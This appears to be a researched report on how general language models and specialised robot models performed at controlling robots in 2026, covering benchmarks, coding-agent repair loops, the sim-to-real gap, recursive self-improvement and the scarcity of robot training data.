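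The newer Astra did very well at playing a toy piano, moving abacus beads and working at a conveyor. Handling household objects was much harder. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models placed only five dishes in total. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had information that it was fragile.

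The laundry result means that better planning and programming had not yet given these language models reliable use of a three-fingered hand. The benchmark tested only language models that write code for one simulated body, so the result doesn't mean that robots in general can't load a washing machine.

### Tests on physical robots

There is less evidence from real machines, partly because testing on them is slow and risky. Zhang and colleagues used simulation for their main results after unsafe actions damaged equipment in their physical trials. Robocurve has run small tests of simple tasks on real arms, using the block, the bowl and the three bottles. Astra stood the bottles upright in every attempt after Codex rewrote its controls.

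The joint research team tested Astra on eight physical set-ups, including single and paired arms, robotic hands, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. It could operate all of them and did particularly well at grasping objects on a table, but it had difficulty with soft materials, precise contact and long jobs. Astra sometimes moved a camera to get a better view before its next action, which is more flexible than repeating a learned movement.

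Astra was worse at judging results. It often struggled to tell whether a physical action had succeeded or which condition it still had to meet. In the team's prototype of a more realistic simulated household, it could lose track of a refrigerator it had left open while working on another step. The simulation kept running while Astra reasoned, so its information about the room was sometimes out of date before it moved. People notice many such changes without planning to look for them. A robot that had to inspect the whole room after every action would be even slower.

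Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that Astra was "not very useful" for now, even though its abilities had shocked people. That seems to fit the evidence from September. The physical tests show that one model can control many kinds of robot without special training for each, but none of the tests involved running a robot for weeks at a real job.

### What the specialised models offer

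Robotics companies have meanwhile been trying to make their own models more general. In August 2026, Generalist showed GEN-1.5, which can learn a task from one human demonstration. When the company asked it to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, the model removed the paper first without being told to. Skild, another robotics company, demonstrated learning from a single example the same month. These are the companies' own demonstrations, and they don't establish how often the models succeed across a wide range of tasks.

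Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that people had long suspected robot models owed all their generalisation to their language-model component. He thinks GEN-1.5 shows that physical data can produce it too. The covered bowl is only weak evidence for this, because Claude Opus 5 soon solved the same problem by controlling an arm directly. But Opus took about sixty times as long as the specialised model, which may determine which one is worth using for a company that moves objects all day.

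Google DeepMind makes broader claims for Gemini Robotics 2. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reports that DeepMind calls it its most advanced VLA and says it can control anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid and coordinate several robots. The article gives no success rates. DeepMind also released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which reasons about the surroundings and directs the robot at a higher level. So even a company with its own leading general-purpose models still develops a separate model for movement.

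The independent benchmarks are better evidence of what specialised training adds. Paimon and its closest competitors beat every language model at manipulation on RoboColiseum, and GalaxeaVLA G0.5 was five times as successful as Astra at RoboDojo's precision tasks. But most specialised policies do badly with unfamiliar instructions or objects, which is where Astra is strongest.

### OpenAI closes its separate robotics team

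In November 2026, OpenAI dissolved its standalone robotics team. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), which summarises reporting by Fortune, the researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, and the applied robotics and hardware staff moved to the products organisation under Greg Brockman. OpenAI confirmed the change and said it was meant to speed up its work on robots.

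OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021) quotes OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba as saying that a lack of data had held the work back. The team was best known for a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube in 20% to 60% of attempts. OpenAI formed a new team in 2024 and worked with the humanoid robot company Figure until February 2025, when Figure decided to develop its own AI.

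OpenAI's official reason in 2026 was almost the opposite of the one it gave in 2020. The company says its researchers expected at the start of the year to build robot models on Sora, its video generator, because a model has to represent how objects move to produce realistic video. It says they then found that general models such as Astra could control robots directly. If OpenAI is right, it can now make progress without waiting for enough robot data.

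The reorganisation is some evidence that OpenAI believes this, but weaker evidence that the belief is correct. The company was also trying to save money. Infobae reports that it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, and that chief executive Sam Altman was campaigning to cut what he called side quests and had already dropped Sora. Moving the team into larger groups could serve both aims. OpenAI hasn't left hardware altogether. Unwire.hk reports that it is developing a humanoid robot, which Altman hopes to show publicly in 2027.

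### Will general models replace specialised ones?

The best argument for general models is that they bring a robot knowledge that its own training data could hardly cover. A household contains thousands of objects, and people describe them in unpredictable ways. Astra scored only 31% on open-ended RoboDojo tasks, but DM0.5 scored 2%. General models also receive investment from companies that have no interest in robotics but pay for better coding and office agents, and robots can benefit from the same improvements in vision and planning. The progress between the two stages of Project Fetch fits this account, because Anthropic had not been trying to produce it.

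Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes OpenAI's reorganisation as a sign that the company no longer regards robotics as a special problem. On that view, controlling a robot is another application of general intelligence, like programming or legal work. Shi still sees a role for small specialised models on the robot's own computer, because language models are slow and need a constant connection.

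Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs the company Walden Robotics, emphasises the experience of robotics companies, which already have machines working in factories and use the data from them to adapt to each job. A general model may identify what a part is for but not how it tends to stick in a particular fixture. Tedrake has a commercial interest in this argument, as Florence does in doubting that any current model will dominate robotics in the long run. OpenAI has the opposite interest. The benchmark results are a better guide than any of their predictions, and so far the results support part of each position.

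The main disagreement is whether dexterity improves with general intelligence or depends on long physical practice. In the first case, each new language model should need less help from a robot policy. In the second, general models will keep choosing the right tile but failing to put it down properly. Astra's results with extra steps are consistent with both accounts. It completed far more precision tasks when it had more chances, but a model that needs ten times as many movements is compensating for poor dexterity and lacks the skill of a policy that succeeds the first time. A large rise in first-attempt success at inserting and pouring, with no additional tools or demonstrations, would be stronger evidence that dexterity improves with general intelligence.

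For the next few years, robots seem more likely to combine general-purpose and specialised models than to rely on either kind alone. The joint research team had Astra review and adjust the movements that π0.5 proposed, and the two together did substantially better than either alone. In July, every language model that supervised MolmoAct on familiar tasks had made its performance worse. The benchmarks differ, but the change suggests that general models are getting better at detecting when a specialised policy needs help. Constant review used a great many tokens, so the team reduced the number by having Astra check longer sequences of movements at a time. A robot built this way could use the large model when something unfamiliar happened and leave routine movements to the small one on board.

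## Can coding agents improve robots as they improve software?

Coding agents can already repair robot programs much as they repair software, with very good results in simulation. On one set of simulated tasks, a repair loop raised the success rate from 14% to 62% with the same language model, and newer models raised it to at least 96%. The method also works on real robots, but there each test takes minutes, wears out equipment and may give the wrong result. No study has yet shown a robot getting better at improving itself.

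### Repairing a failed grasp

Li and colleagues illustrate the repair loop with a simulated robot that has to put a moka pot on a stove. The details are invented, but existing systems carry out every step. A coding agent writes a program that finds the pot, grasps it by the handle and lifts it. When the agent runs the program, the gripper closes on air beside the handle.

The agent looks at images from just before and after the grasp, then rereads its code. It finds that the grasp routine aims at the centre of the pot's outline in the camera image. It changes the target to the handle and runs the program again from 50 starting positions. The robot lifts the pot from most of them, so the agent adds a short note about the failure and the fix to a library that agents working on other tasks can read.

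Finding the fault is the hardest of these steps to copy from software. When a program crashes, the error message usually shows the line where it stopped. But a robot that comes back without the pot may have misjudged where the pot was, chosen a bad grasp, planned an impossible path or dropped the pot on the way. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) narrows down the cause with an execution engine that runs the program and records the inputs, outputs and images for every function the program calls.

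In one simulated household task, a robot could see a radio on a table but never reached it. The record showed that the vision software had located the radio correctly, but the route planner kept returning errors. The program was sending the robot to a spot within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, inside the margin that the planner keeps clear to avoid collisions. The agent rewrote the program to try approaching from other directions, and the robot picked up the radio.

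The system, also called ASPIRE, stored the general lesson to try other sides of an object when the planner rejects positions near an obstacle. A lesson enters the library only after a fresh agent uses it to reproduce the success on the original task. ASPIRE checks each lesson only once, so some may become outdated or misleading as the library grows.

### How much the loop adds

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models program robots when they cannot revise their code. The models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes or passing an object between two arms. None did as well as experienced robot programmers, whose programs succeeded 88.5% of the time. The comparison favoured the programmers, who could test and debug their programs first.

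The models depended heavily on ready-made functions. They succeeded more often when given functions for whole steps than when they had to combine basic ones, such as outlining an object in an image or calculating joint angles. Letting the models read error messages and try again improved most of their results. With this feedback and written descriptions of what had changed in the scene, models using basic functions did better than models that had ready-made functions but only one attempt. Results were worse with raw camera images than with text feedback alone. The latest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may handle images better.

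Lu and colleagues tested ASPIRE, which has a full repair loop, on LIBERO-Pro, a version of the LIBERO household tasks that moves the objects or changes the task. With Claude Opus 4.6, success averaged 14% without the execution engine and 62% with it. In the breakdown in *ASPIRE*, the whole increase comes from the engine, though Li and colleagues credit part of it to the skill library. A search procedure then raised success to 72%. In each round, the agent wrote several new programs based on the three best so far and the ways they had failed.

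These scores measure how well an agent can prepare a robot for a known job, because ASPIRE debugged its program for each task on 15 layouts before the test on 50 others. Lu and colleagues also tested the library on longer tasks that ASPIRE had not practised. With lessons from 90 short tasks, ASPIRE still failed most attempts, but it succeeded in 31% of them, compared with 4% for the agent from *CaP-X*. Its success rate rose steadily as the library drew on more tasks, which is good evidence that the lessons carry over to new ones.

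The same loop works much better with a stronger model. On ten LIBERO-Pro tasks with displaced objects and an initially empty library, ASPIRE succeeded 15% of the time with GPT-6 Luna, 56% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5.5 at $12 per task, while Opus 5 reached only 91% at $60. The search procedure added at most two percentage points to the strongest models' average scores, partly because they had few failures left to fix.

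The stronger models also found different strategies. One task was to put an upright book under a shelf that was too low for the robot's hand to fit under while holding the book. Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet and got stuck, and its program never succeeded. Opus 5.5 wrote a program that knocked the book flat and pushed it under the shelf, which worked in 68% of attempts.

### Tools for the model to use

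An agent can write a complete program in advance, or it can write tools for a model to choose from during the task. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach with a system called URAI. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote most of the tools, each of which carries out a whole movement, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. A second model chose a tool, looked at the result and chose again.

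The researchers compared URAI with direct control, in which the same model chose every position of the robot's fingertips. Across five RoboDojo tasks and four models, success rose from 18% with direct control to 53% with URAI, with 100 attempts for each. More than half of the extra successes came from a block-swapping task, which direct control never completed in 20 attempts and URAI completed 19 times. The tools for that task already included a procedure for placing a block on a pad, so part of the gain came from work done before the test. On the other four tasks together, success still rose from 22.5% to 42.5%.

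Two of the models were also compared using the same tools in two ways. They succeeded in 24% of attempts when they wrote a complete program in advance, and in 56% when they decided what to do after each movement. A person who operated the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, while the best model succeeded in 15. Most of the tasks were therefore possible with these tools, and the models' choices probably caused many of the remaining failures.

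Better tools can help on real hardware too. In Robocurve's bottle test, control tools built with Codex raised GPT-6 Astra's successes from five in ten to ten in ten and cut the median time by about three-quarters. According to Laurente-Ticong, both sets of controls had the same allowance of model calls. The average model cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Counting failed attempts, the cost per success fell from about $329 to $13.

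If the tools made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success this large in only about 3% of such tests. The result covers only one simple task, though, and part of the gain came from removing the wait between commands, which later versions can't do again.

### Writing what a robot learns from

A coding agent can also improve a robot indirectly, by writing what its policy learns from. Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023) writes reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour in reinforcement learning. After each round of training in simulation, a language model revises the formula based on the results. If an arm has learned only to hover over a plate, for example, the new formula can award points for lifting the plate. Zhou, Yang and colleagues note in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) that Eureka optimised a separate reward for each of 29 tasks.

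Eurekaverse applies the idea to training environments by having a language model write obstacle courses on which a robot learns parkour. The system has to train a policy on a course to find out whether the course is useful, so each test takes much longer than a software test. Li and colleagues report that a full run costs about $15 in language-model charges but occupies eight graphics processors for about 24 hours.

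In a more recent system, ENPIRE, coding agents rewrite the training software itself after experiments on real robots. This takes a lot of human preparation. Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues point out in *SimEX* (2026) that ENPIRE relies on carefully engineered equipment to reset the scene, check whether each attempt succeeded and monitor safety.

### The sim-to-real gap

A simulator avoids most of that work, but a program that works in simulation may fail on the physical machine. Researchers call this difference in behaviour the sim-to-real gap. Simulators simplify friction, flexible parts and contact, and they may use wrong values for quantities that nobody has measured. The gap is a particular problem for an agent that searches for high scores, since it may find a solution that works only because of an error in the simulator.

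*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for robots whose bodies agents had designed. The agents had to design a robot and write a timed motor program to take it across an obstacle, such as a ramp, a gap or a rope. They could use toy-style building bricks, gears and motors, plus one custom 3D-printable part. There were ten obstacles, each at three levels of difficulty.

The researchers based their first simulator on public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in simulation, and people built all of them. None crossed the real obstacle in 44 total tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears moved out of mesh. The simulator had assumed, for example, that a friction pin could resist a turning force of 24.5 newton-millimetres, but the real pin resisted only 4.5.

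Claude Opus 5.5 then requested measurements of the parts, compared videos of real runs with simulated ones and corrected the simulator. In the corrected simulator, agents solved 98% of the easiest tasks, 70% of the middle ones and 48% of the hardest. Of the designs that passed in simulation, 66% also worked in reality. At the two easier levels the figure was 73%, and it rose to 93% after the agents studied videos of their failures and redesigned the robots.

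A design counted as a success if it crossed the obstacle once in up to three tries, so these figures overstate how reliable the robots were. But the motor programs followed a fixed timetable without sensor feedback, so a small slip early in a run could ruin the rest of it. A robot that used sensors to track its movement might cope with a larger error in the simulator.

Simulating robots also took far less human work than building them. The agents ran 16,427 simulations and automated much of the design, but people still did all the construction. They spent an estimated 240 hours assembling, repairing and testing 135 robots, or nearly two hours per robot.

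SimEX uses a few real trials to decide which simulated results to trust. The agent first builds a rough simulation of the robot's workspace from a photograph, using existing 3D models of objects. It invents tasks, writes a check for success in each one and improves a set of robot functions until they work under varied conditions. It then adapts these functions to the real robot through a short cycle:

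1. The robot attempts the task once.
2. The agent replays the same program in the simulator. If the replay doesn't reproduce what went wrong, the agent corrects the simulator.
3. The agent writes several possible repairs and tests them in the simulator.
4. It chooses one for the next real attempt, or keeps the current version if no repair looks convincing.

Hu and colleagues tried this on folding a towel, scanning a barcode and handling plates. With ten minutes of robot time per task, SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, compared with three for the best alternative. That difference is too large to be luck, even in a small sample. The towel simulation was crude, which suggests an agent can learn a useful procedure from a simulator that models only the broad physics correctly.

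ASPIRE's written lessons also helped on a physical robot. Lu and colleagues gave three skills that the system had learned with one simulated arm to an agent programming a different robot, a real one with two arms. Success at lifting a soda can rose from 13 to 19 of 20 attempts, and the agent used about a ninth as many tokens to write its first working program. For opening and pushing a drawer, success rose from 0 to 11 of 20. The researchers chose a relevant lesson for each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would find the right one in a large library. The agent still had to debug each program on the real robot.

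### What a physical test costs

The software approach transfers most easily when ordinary code can check the robot's behaviour. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026) had models write navigation programs for a wheeled robot and tested them only in simulation. A standard software test suite checked each program, and the models used the failures to repair it. In all five runs, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each produced a program that passed every test within five rounds.

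With a physical robot, a person or a machine has to put the objects back after every attempt. Motors and grippers wear out, and cameras drift out of alignment.

Slow tests also make small improvements hard to detect. Suppose a repair raises a robot's true success rate from 70% to 80%. Researchers need about 290 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. At two minutes per trial, including the reset, the comparison takes more than 19 hours of robot time. A coding agent can try hundreds of minor changes to software and keep those that help, but it can rarely run enough trials on a robot to tell a minor improvement from luck.

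The risk of damage also grows with the number of trials. Zhou and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one harmful event is no greater than the sum of the chances in each round of improvement. If each round has a 1% risk of damaging the robot, the risk over 50 rounds is at most 50%, or about 39% if the risks are independent. Rejected versions count too, because the robot has to try them before the agent can reject them.

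In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra tried to solve a Rubik's Cube with two real robot arms, using a standard solving program to choose the moves and saving lessons as it went. The first attempt ended after 51 minutes and three turns of a face, with the cube unsolved. The second solved it in 39 minutes and five turns, and the third took 77 minutes and 25 turns. Between the first and third attempts, the time per turn fell from about 17 minutes to 3, and the model cost per turn fell from $16.85 to $2.89.

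This is encouraging evidence that a robot can get faster through practice, but three attempts are too few to show how much faster it would get with more. A person also gave Astra initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between attempts.

### When the judge is wrong

A repair loop is limited by the accuracy of its test for success. In simulation, a program can read the exact position of every object. On a real robot, the test may rely on a person, a sensor or a vision model that processes images of the result. A gripper sensor can register a firm grasp without detecting that the robot has picked up the wrong object.

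FailBench is a benchmark for estimating how often automatic judges go wrong. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 judges based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real successes that a judge recognises and the share of real failures that it recognises.

A judge with a score of 0.77 can give misleading feedback. Suppose it correctly classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. The judge accepts about 15 of the 20 successes but also about 18 of the 80 failures, so more than half of the attempts it accepts are failures. If the robot instead succeeds in 80 attempts, only about 7% of those accepted are failures. The judge is therefore least useful early on, when the robot fails most often.

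Searching through many repairs makes the problem worse. If an agent tests 20 useless repairs once each, and the judge has a 23% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. Repeating the tests helps if the errors are random, but not much if the judge makes the same mistake every time, for example because the camera can't see behind the pot.

Simulated tests can also have faulty success conditions. Li and colleagues report that about a quarter of the failed attempts analyzed for OpenRUA, a robot-programming system, involved a condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. A robot could therefore follow the instruction correctly and still fail, and an agent relying on the result might change a program that was already right. Software tests can contain similar errors, but a programmer can usually rerun one easily and inspect the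 result.

### Has a robot improved the way it improves?

A robot can keep getting better while the method that improves it stays the same, so continued improvement isn't necessarily recursive self-improvement. Zhou and colleagues separate the system that performs tasks from the procedure that improves it. For ASPIRE, the system includes the robot's programs and the library of lessons, while the procedure includes the methods that diagnose failures and decide which lessons to keep. They use this distinction to define six levels.

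| Level | What the system changes by itself | Where performance improves |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with people's help | Not applicable |
| L1 | How it performs a task | The same task |
| L2 | How it performs a task and how it improves | The same task |
| L3 | How it performs tasks | Other tasks |
| L4 | How it performs tasks and how it improves | Other tasks |
| L5 | As at L4, and each new improvement procedure works better than the last | Other tasks, in an independent test |

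Only L5 counts as demonstrated recursive self-improvement in the physical world. The evidence must come from tasks and a scoring rule that the system can't read, train on or change. A task counts as different only if it needs a new skill or a new sequence of skills. Taking a cup from a table and from the top of a cabinet are the same task, but taking it from a closed cabinet is a different one because the robot has to open the door first.

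The most important comparison changes only the improvement procedure. Suppose a robot's success rate rises from 40% to 60% in one round, and the robot then revises its procedure and reaches 75%. The second gain might come from the revised procedure or from the experience the robot has collected. To find out which, researchers would have to return to the robot as it was at 60% and run both procedures from there, with the same data and number of trials. If the old procedure also reaches 75%, the revision made no difference.

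Zhou and colleagues found no L5 system in the literature they surveyed. ASPIRE's growing library helped with new combinations of skills, which seems to fit L3, but its methods of diagnosis and search stayed fixed. Eureka's reward formulas are part of the improvement procedure, but each was for a single task. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in another review that October, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. Some physical systems had changed the knowledge or tools of the component that makes improvements, but no study had separated the gain due to recursion from other gains.

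The lack of evidence is a weak reason to think that such improvement is impossible. Zhou and colleagues accept experience from a physics simulator as well as from real robots, so the cost of physical trials can't fully explain why nobody has shown it. The field also has no benchmark for measuring such improvement, and Luo and colleagues have only recently proposed a two-round experiment that would isolate the effect. No one has estimated a robotics equivalent of *r*, which measures whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

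ASPIRE's two largest gains came from its execution engine, which added 48 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.6, and from replacing that model with a newer one, which added about 35 more without any search. ASPIRE never changes its language model, so the second gain depended on research outside the robot's own improvement loop. Faster AI research could therefore improve robots even if they never learn to improve themselves, as long as each new model can still be tested well enough to show which of its programs work.

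## Will scarce data and poor touch hold robots back?

Scarce data and poor touch will probably slow progress in robotics, but neither looks like a permanent barrier. Companies now collect robot data much faster than the rate assumed in the best-known warning about scarcity. Robots with no sense of touch have learned chores that an experienced roboticist thought would require it. The hardest remaining problems are working reliably in unfamiliar places and doing delicate work where no camera can see.

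### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The internet is full of text and pictures but has almost no recordings that pair camera images with a robot's motor commands. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, describes this gap in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which many robots and operators had needed most of a year to collect. At that pace, a robot dataset to match ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years to collect.

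Goldberg takes the figure from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't give a reading speed. His article counts both text and images, but in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) he describes the same figure as text alone. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, made a similar estimate with explicit rates: 1.3 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per word and 300 words a minute. With those rates, the calculation is

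years of reading = tokens / (1.3 × 300 × 525,600)

The last number is the minutes in a year, so the calculation assumes the person reads nonstop. At that rate, they would read about 205 million tokens in a year and about 20 trillion in 100,000 years. Sawtell-Rickson's own answer was 20,000 years, so the result depends a lot on how much text one assumes and how many hours a day the person reads.

The assumption that collection would stay at one year of data per year has already failed.

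| Data | Hours | Years, day and night | Times smaller than 100,000 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robot data collected for π0, 2024 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 |
| Generalist's GEN-0, 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 |
| Generalist's GEN-1, 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 |
| First-person video available to a typical laboratory, 2026 | 1 to 9 million | 114 to 1,030 | 100 to 880 |

The last row uses a rough estimate from roboticist Eric Jang, and most of the newer data don't come from robots. Still, Generalist added about 230,000 hours in the five months between its two models, a rate of about 63 years of data per year. At that pace, it would need about 1,600 years to reach Goldberg's total, or about 11 years if the pace doubled every year.

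Money could also shorten the wait, for example by paying for the larger robot fleets that *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* suggests. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which 100,000 operators working 2,000 hours a year could record in a little over four years. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion, not including the cost of the robots. A large industry could afford that if it expected training on the data to work.

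Whether they would work depends on a less certain assumption, that a model learns as much from an hour of movement as from an hour of reading. Sawtell-Rickson points out that language is very dense, so an hour of text may teach a model more than an hour of wiping tables. Goldberg also expects robots to need more data than chatbots. But a robot model can be built on a language model, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch what a table is. Nobody has measured how an hour of movement compares with an hour of reading, so the 100,000-year figure is better evidence that robot data were scarce in 2025 than of how long robots will take to learn.

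Goldberg himself accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He doubts that it will happen soon.

### Where more data could come from

Teleoperation gives the cleanest recordings because the robot records its own joint movements exactly. But eight hours of an operator's work yield only eight hours of data. The roboticist Benjie Holson writes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) that operators also usually can't feel the forces at the robot's wrist, have no sense of touch through its fingers and can do little with those fingers beyond opening and closing them. Judging from videos, he guessed that robots trained this way were accurate to about one to three centimetres.

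Wearable recorders collect data without a robot. Generalist uses "data hands", which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers that record small movements and images while people do manual work. The wearer can feel an object through the pincers, so they handle it more naturally than a teleoperator would, but the recording doesn't include what they feel.

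Ordinary video is far more plentiful than robot data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but flat images don't show exactly how fingers moved in three dimensions, and he doesn't expect computer vision to solve this in the foreseeable future. First-person video has still proved useful. Nvidia's *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on up to 20,000 hours of it, and their performance on real robots improved with each increase. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) got its best results by adding both first-person video and recordings from handheld grippers to its robot data. In *UniWAM* (2026), differences between human and robot bodies seemed to hinder learning when data was scarce, but larger datasets appeared to let knowledge carry over between the two.

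Simulation can give robots unlimited practice, and it works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It works less well for handling objects because of the sim-to-real gap, the mismatch between simulation and the real world. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

A learned world model could replace the simulator's hand-written physics. This is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens after a given movement, so a robot could practise inside the model's predictions. But if the recordings contain few slipping glasses or jammed plugs, the model may predict them wrongly, and the robot could learn a grip that fails, as it might in a bad simulator. *UniWAM* combines a world model with a policy, but its scaling results come from recorded human and robot data, so they don't show whether practice in predicted scenes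 would help.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already doing paid work. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data in four years. They still drop a package a few times an hour and need people to help. Conventional engineering made the machines reliable enough to sell, and their data then helped Ambi develop a machine that stacks packages. Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach, but it has clearly worked for a narrow job. It helps less with household chores or repairs, because the general-purpose robots needed to collect that data don't yet exist.

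The remaining option is to need less robot data. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, Jang (2026) says he used to believe that home robots would require millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks a model can learn general skills from other sources, then adapt to a particular robot with little data. He describes a typical 2026 dataset as a pyramid, with millions of hours of first-person video at the bottom, then hundreds of thousands from handheld grippers, tens of thousands from teleoperated robots, and a few hours of excellent demonstrations on the target machine at the top.

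In a test by Physical Intelligence, knowledge from language models alone didn't replace robot data. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's VLA learned a set of difficult chores, most from under nine hours of data each, and succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. The company gave the same training to a vision-language model that had no earlier training on robot data. That model never succeeded at a chore and completed 9% of the steps on average, compared with 72% for the VLA. This result may not hold for the newest general models, because GPT-6 Astra has since controlled robots without a robot policy. But Astra was weakest at precise movement, where physical data probably matters most.

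### Does more data make robots better?

Language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. A reliable scaling law for robots would let a company estimate how much another million hours of data would improve its robots. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims to have found one and declares that robotics is "No Longer Limited By Data".

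Generalist pre-trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then trained each model further on particular tasks. It measured how far each model's predicted next movement was from the recorded one. This error fell along a smooth curve as data increased. According to the review *Physical AI* (2026), models with about one billion parameters stopped improving with more data, while those with seven billion or more continued to improve.

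A lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean a better robot. The error measures how much single predicted movements differ from those in a recording, where everything is where the demonstrator left it. When a robot is working, each movement starts from the results of its earlier ones, and a small mistake may put it in a position that no recording contains. *Mind to Hand* (2025) also bases its scaling law on prediction error, so the law has the same limitation.

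Several other studies measured success on real robots. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used 25 tasks and three types of robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared four kinds of policy on a cheap arm and reached a more sceptical conclusion than the others.

| Study | What varied | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | Data and model size | Prediction error | Error fell, except that small models levelled off |
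| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video | Prediction error and real task completion | Both improved together |
| *UniWAM* | Hours of robot and human data | Prediction error and real success | Both improved together |
| *GigaBrain-0.7* | Amount of data | Prediction error and real performance | Both improved, and performance rose most on a task with a soft object |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Real success | Success rose on all three robots |
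| *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* | Type of policy and number of demonstrations | Prediction error and real success | Error ranked the policies in the wrong order |

These results are compatible. A lower error usually comes with a more capable robot when researchers add data and keep the model the same, but the error can be badly misleading when they compare different models. In the last study, even copies of one policy trained from different random starting points had almost identical errors but different success rates. Some training changes made the robot better or worse without affecting the error. GEN-0's curve is therefore good evidence that Generalist's models learn more from more data, but weaker evidence about how often they finish a job.

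Success rates are also hard to measure precisely. If a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 trials, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Curves with many different slopes could fit a few such points, which is one reason *Physical AI* finds no reliable general link between prediction error and success. The review's most consistent finding is that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. It also cites Barreiros and colleagues (2026), who found that a pre-trained model needed three to five times less data for a new task than one trained on that task alone.

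It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in Generalist's GEN-1 model came from data. The company told The Robot Report that the model raised average success on a set of tasks from 64% to 99%, with one hour of robot data for each task. But Generalist AI's *GEN-1* describes a full redesign of the model as well as a dataset of half a million hours, and the company has an obvious interest in crediting the dataset.

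Even a dependable scaling law could be discouraging. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied inserting pegs, stacking blocks and rolling a ball, with software providing the demonstrations. The failure rate followed a power law:

failure rate = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

Here *N* is the number of demonstrations, and *a* and *b* depend on the task. If *b* is 0.5, four times as much data halves the failure rate. Going from 90% success to 99% then takes 100 times as much data.

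Tasks that allow less error need much more data. For a fixed success rate, the study found that

log *N* = *k*/(*P* − *c*) + constant

where *P* is the error the task allows and *c* is a limit that is the same at every success rate tested. Suppose *c* is one millimetre and a robot needs 100 demonstrations when it can be five millimetres off. With *k* set so that three millimetres takes 1,000 demonstrations, two millimetres takes 100,000. At one millimetre, no number would be enough. A company in that position would need a better sensor, gripper or method.

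### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT whose companies built the Roomba and several families of factory robots, thinks most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he explains that these companies want a humanoid to take over a person's job without any change to the workplace, so it has to handle objects about as well as a person does. He calls expecting this within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

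Employers can change the work, though. A machine doesn't need fingers to hold a screwdriver if engineers bolt the screwdriver to its arm. Engineers can also add pins that guide parts into place, or let a robot swap a whole broken module so that the delicate repair happens on a bench. Brooks himself gives the example of online shops, which adopted soft packaging that suction cups can lift easily, while suction cups developed alongside it. Such changes mostly don't weaken his case against humanoid robots that replace workers without changes to the workplace. But they matter for the broader move to AI-operated machinery, because machines that build machines can work in factories designed for them.

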